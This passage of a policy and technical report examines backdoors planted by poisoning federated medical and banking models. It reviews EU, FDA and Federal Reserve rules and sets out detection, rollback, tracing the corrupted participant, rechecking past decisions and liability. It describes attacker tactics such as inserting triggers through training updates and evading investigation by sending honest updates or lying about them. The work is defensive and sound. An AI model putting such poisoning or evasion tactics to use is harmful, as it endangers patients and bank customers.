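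These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. National authorities have had enforcement powers since August 2026 (Data Protection Report, 2026), but they have no high-risk duties to enforce yet.

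A system on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private consortium could therefore release a diagnostic model in July 2028 and use it for years without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new updates would count as a significant change.

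The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. It must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 15. The rules for medical AI could change again, because the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical-device law and the AI Act's list of product laws.

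### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA's guidance on planned changes lets a manufacturer describe future updates to a model, and how it will test them, when it first applies for approval. This suits a federated model that hospitals retrain regularly, but every retraining also gives a corrupted participant another opportunity to insert a backdoor. Testing only overall accuracy after each update would not be enough to rule one out.

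Abtahi and colleagues, whose review reflects policies as of late 2025, conclude that FDA rules focus on drift and give little attention to deliberate attacks. They recommend mandatory tests of resistance to poisoning before approval, monitoring for signs of poisoning afterwards, and a way to report suspected manipulation. They make the same criticism of the EU AI Act. The criticism is fair with regard to testing, but they overlook Article 15's explicit mention of poisoning.

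A mandatory test would probably catch crude backdoors, but could give false confidence about the rest. A duty to keep training records and old model versions may be more useful, because these would help investigators whatever kind of trigger the attacker chose.

### Banks

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced both SR 11-7 and the separate guidance on models for detecting money laundering. The regulators also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

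The new guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI. It recommends that banks validate a model, normally before first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

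The guidance does not mention poisoning, but two of its recommendations could help expose a backdoor. It recommends that banks consider how models that rely on the same data could fail together, as the members' copies of a federated model would. It also suggests comparing a model with others, which could reveal a fault that the others do not share. The guidance acknowledges that a bank may never see the data behind a vendor's model, but still expects the bank to understand and monitor the model. A member of a federation is in a similar position with the other members' records.

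The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets requirements for security testing, incident reporting and the use of outside suppliers. These requirements could make it harder for an intruder to reach a bank's training server. They are less suited to finding a backdoor already in the model, because the bank's computers keep working normally while the model approves fraudulent payments.

### Does privacy law hamper detection?

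Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. In their view, the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit hospitals' ability to link patients' records, search them for anomalies and audit one another.

The most detailed example is a scenario in which hundreds of fake patients plant false medical histories. To find them, a health system would have to look for suspicious patterns across different people's visits, and the law limits such searches. The health system may also need the results of the search before it can legally justify running it.

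But the same paper concedes that both laws allow processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. HIPAA also permits research under conditions such as ethics approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. Abtahi and colleagues describe the obstacles as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. They add that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

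The problem is also usually easier in a federation than the fake-patient scenario suggests, because hospitals can pool their error counts for each group of patients without linking anyone's records.

Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has allowed providers and users of high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The provision does not mention backdoors, but a check for bias could find a backdoor that makes a model fail for one ethnic group, because the failure would look like bias.

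Sharing totals can still raise legal questions. Casaletto and colleagues explain that the GDPR does not regulate anonymous data, but that its text and the EU's highest court appear to define "anonymous" differently. Under the text, data are anonymous if no one is reasonably likely to identify a person, while the court seems to require that identification be practically impossible. A total for four patients with a rare disease might not meet the stricter test. Casaletto and colleagues warn that this uncertainty can lead institutions to share less even when the risk is small.

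Privacy law therefore probably slows detection, but more through caution and paperwork than through outright prohibition. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that privacy protections could delay detection in the European Health Data Space by 12 to 24 months, but they do not compare detection times with and without those protections.

### Stopping the model or returning to an earlier version

The Federal Reserve suggests that banks prepare procedures for dealing with model problems, but lets them choose the steps. The first step after an alarm should be to save the current model, its earlier versions and the logs, because any repair could overwrite the evidence.

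Switching off the model can do more harm than the backdoor. In the hospital network described earlier, the backdoor caused nine missed diagnoses a year. If the model also helps radiologists find 60 cancers a year that they would otherwise miss, switching it off for three months would lead to about 15 missed diagnoses, while leaving it on would lead to about two. If the hospital knows which patients the backdoor affects, it can withhold the model's output only for those patients. Otherwise, radiologists could record their own reading of each scan before they see the model's answer.

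A bank has less time, because a fraudster who notices an investigation can use the trigger as often as possible before the bank blocks it. The bank could immediately limit the amounts that the model can approve alone and send analysts the payments that resemble the known frauds.

The next option is to return to an earlier version of the model, if one predates the backdoor. If the coordinator kept the model from each of 300 rounds, it could run every version on the 18 scans known to have received a false all-clear, which takes only 5,400 predictions. Testing every version is safer than testing only a few, because a backdoor can fade and return between rounds.

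An old version may have become less accurate as patients and equipment changed. If the backdoor came with the starting model from a vendor, every version will contain it.

### Finding the source

To find out which participant planted the backdoor, the federation can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different participant each time. In the hospital example, the backdoored model missed 18 of the 20 ill patients with the trigger. If the model retrained without hospital C misses only two and the other retrained models still miss about 18 each, C's contribution is the likely source.

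The federation should also retrain once with all five hospitals. An attacker who knows about the investigation could send honest updates during retraining, and the backdoor would disappear from every retrained model. That would suggest that something changed since the original training, but it would not identify the hospital responsible.

If the fault remains no matter which hospital is left out, it may have come from the starting model, or two hospitals may have each contributed enough to plant the backdoor on its own. Retraining without each possible pair of hospitals would take ten more runs with five hospitals and 1,225 with fifty. Leaving out an honest hospital can also change the results, particularly if it treats most of the patients with a rare disease.

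If the coordinator stored the updates, it could investigate without relying on the attacker to repeat the attack. In the earlier example, removing the fifth hospital's value of 0.90 changes the average from 0.50 to 0.40. This calculation is exact only for the first corrupted round. In later rounds, the honest hospitals trained from a model the attacker had already changed, so their updates would have been different without the attack.

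With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the total, 2.50. If it asks the hospitals for their values after an alarm, the dishonest hospital can claim to have sent 0.40. The claimed values then add up to 2.00 instead of 2.50, so the coordinator knows that somebody is lying but can't tell who.

Some designs would allow the federation to trace the update later. If pairs of hospitals disguise their updates with shared random numbers, the coordinator could store the disguised updates and the hospitals could keep the numbers. After an alarm, they could work together to reveal every update. A dishonest hospital could lie about its numbers, but each of its four partners would have a record that contradicts it.

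This would also expose the honest hospitals' updates, which can reveal information about patients. The members could agree in advance that only an outside investigator may see them, and only after an alarm. The federation would give up some of the privacy that secure aggregation provides in return for a chance of finding the attacker.

Even a successful trace identifies only an organization and does not show whether the cause was an insider, an intruder or an honest mistake.

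### Warnings, past decisions and repair

The coordinator should warn the other participants without waiting to identify the source, because they are all using the same model. One of the recipients may be the attacker, so each participant's logs should be secured before the warning goes out. In the warning, the coordinator can tell hospitals which patients to recheck without revealing what investigators know about the source.

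The recheck takes much less work if investigators know the trigger. Suppose the backdoored model was in use for two years. If the trigger is known, the hospital network has to reread about 200 scans to find the 18 diagnoses that staff missed. If it is unknown, the network could reread the scans that the model cleared but a sound second model marks as diseased. At the error rates used earlier, there would be about 11,200 of these scans, and the second model would still miss one or two of the 18 patients. The hospitals should start with patients whose treatment would have changed most with an earlier diagnosis.

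A bank can rescore past payments and try to recover stolen money. It should also re-examine transfers that may have involved money laundering and reconsider applicants whom a backdoored credit model wrongly rejected. Hospitals and banks must correct the false "healthy" and "legitimate" labels in their records before retraining on them, or the new model could learn the same fault.

The quickest repair is further training on clean data, though retraining did not remove every backdoor in the earlier experiments. Training a new model without the corrupted participant is safer if investigators have identified the right participant, but the new model loses any benefit from that participant's legitimate records.

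Once investigators know the trigger, they can test the repair directly, although rare triggers leave few test cases. Suppose the repaired model misses two of the 20 ill patients with the trigger, as a sound model would. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 28%. Even that rate would be far below the original 90%, but the test would not prove that the backdoor has gone.

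### Who is answerable

Responsibility under the GDPR depends on who decides why and how an organization processes personal data. Hospitals that make these decisions together are *joint controllers* and must agree how to divide their responsibilities. Casaletto and colleagues note that regulators and courts look at what each organization actually does, so a contract that calls a hospital a mere data supplier may not protect it.

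If joint controllers are liable for a breach of data protection law, each can be held liable for all the resulting harm, even if another member caused it. A hospital avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Secure aggregation can make this difficult, because an honest hospital may have no way to show what it sent. Records that could identify a dishonest hospital would also help the others prove that they were not responsible.

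These rules would not necessarily decide who pays for a missed tumour. A patient would more likely claim under national law on medical negligence or defective products, and might sue the hospital that treated them even if another hospital planted the backdoor.

The AI Act places the main duties on the provider, so a consortium should decide before release which organization that is. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components that specifies what information and technical access they will give. This would help if the backdoor came from a vendor's starting model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models, so a consortium that starts from a small open-source network may have no supplier obliged to help.

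The US Federal Reserve's guidance makes each bank responsible for managing the risks of the models it uses, including models from outside suppliers. A bank in a federation would therefore still have to explain its own monitoring if another member planted the backdoor.
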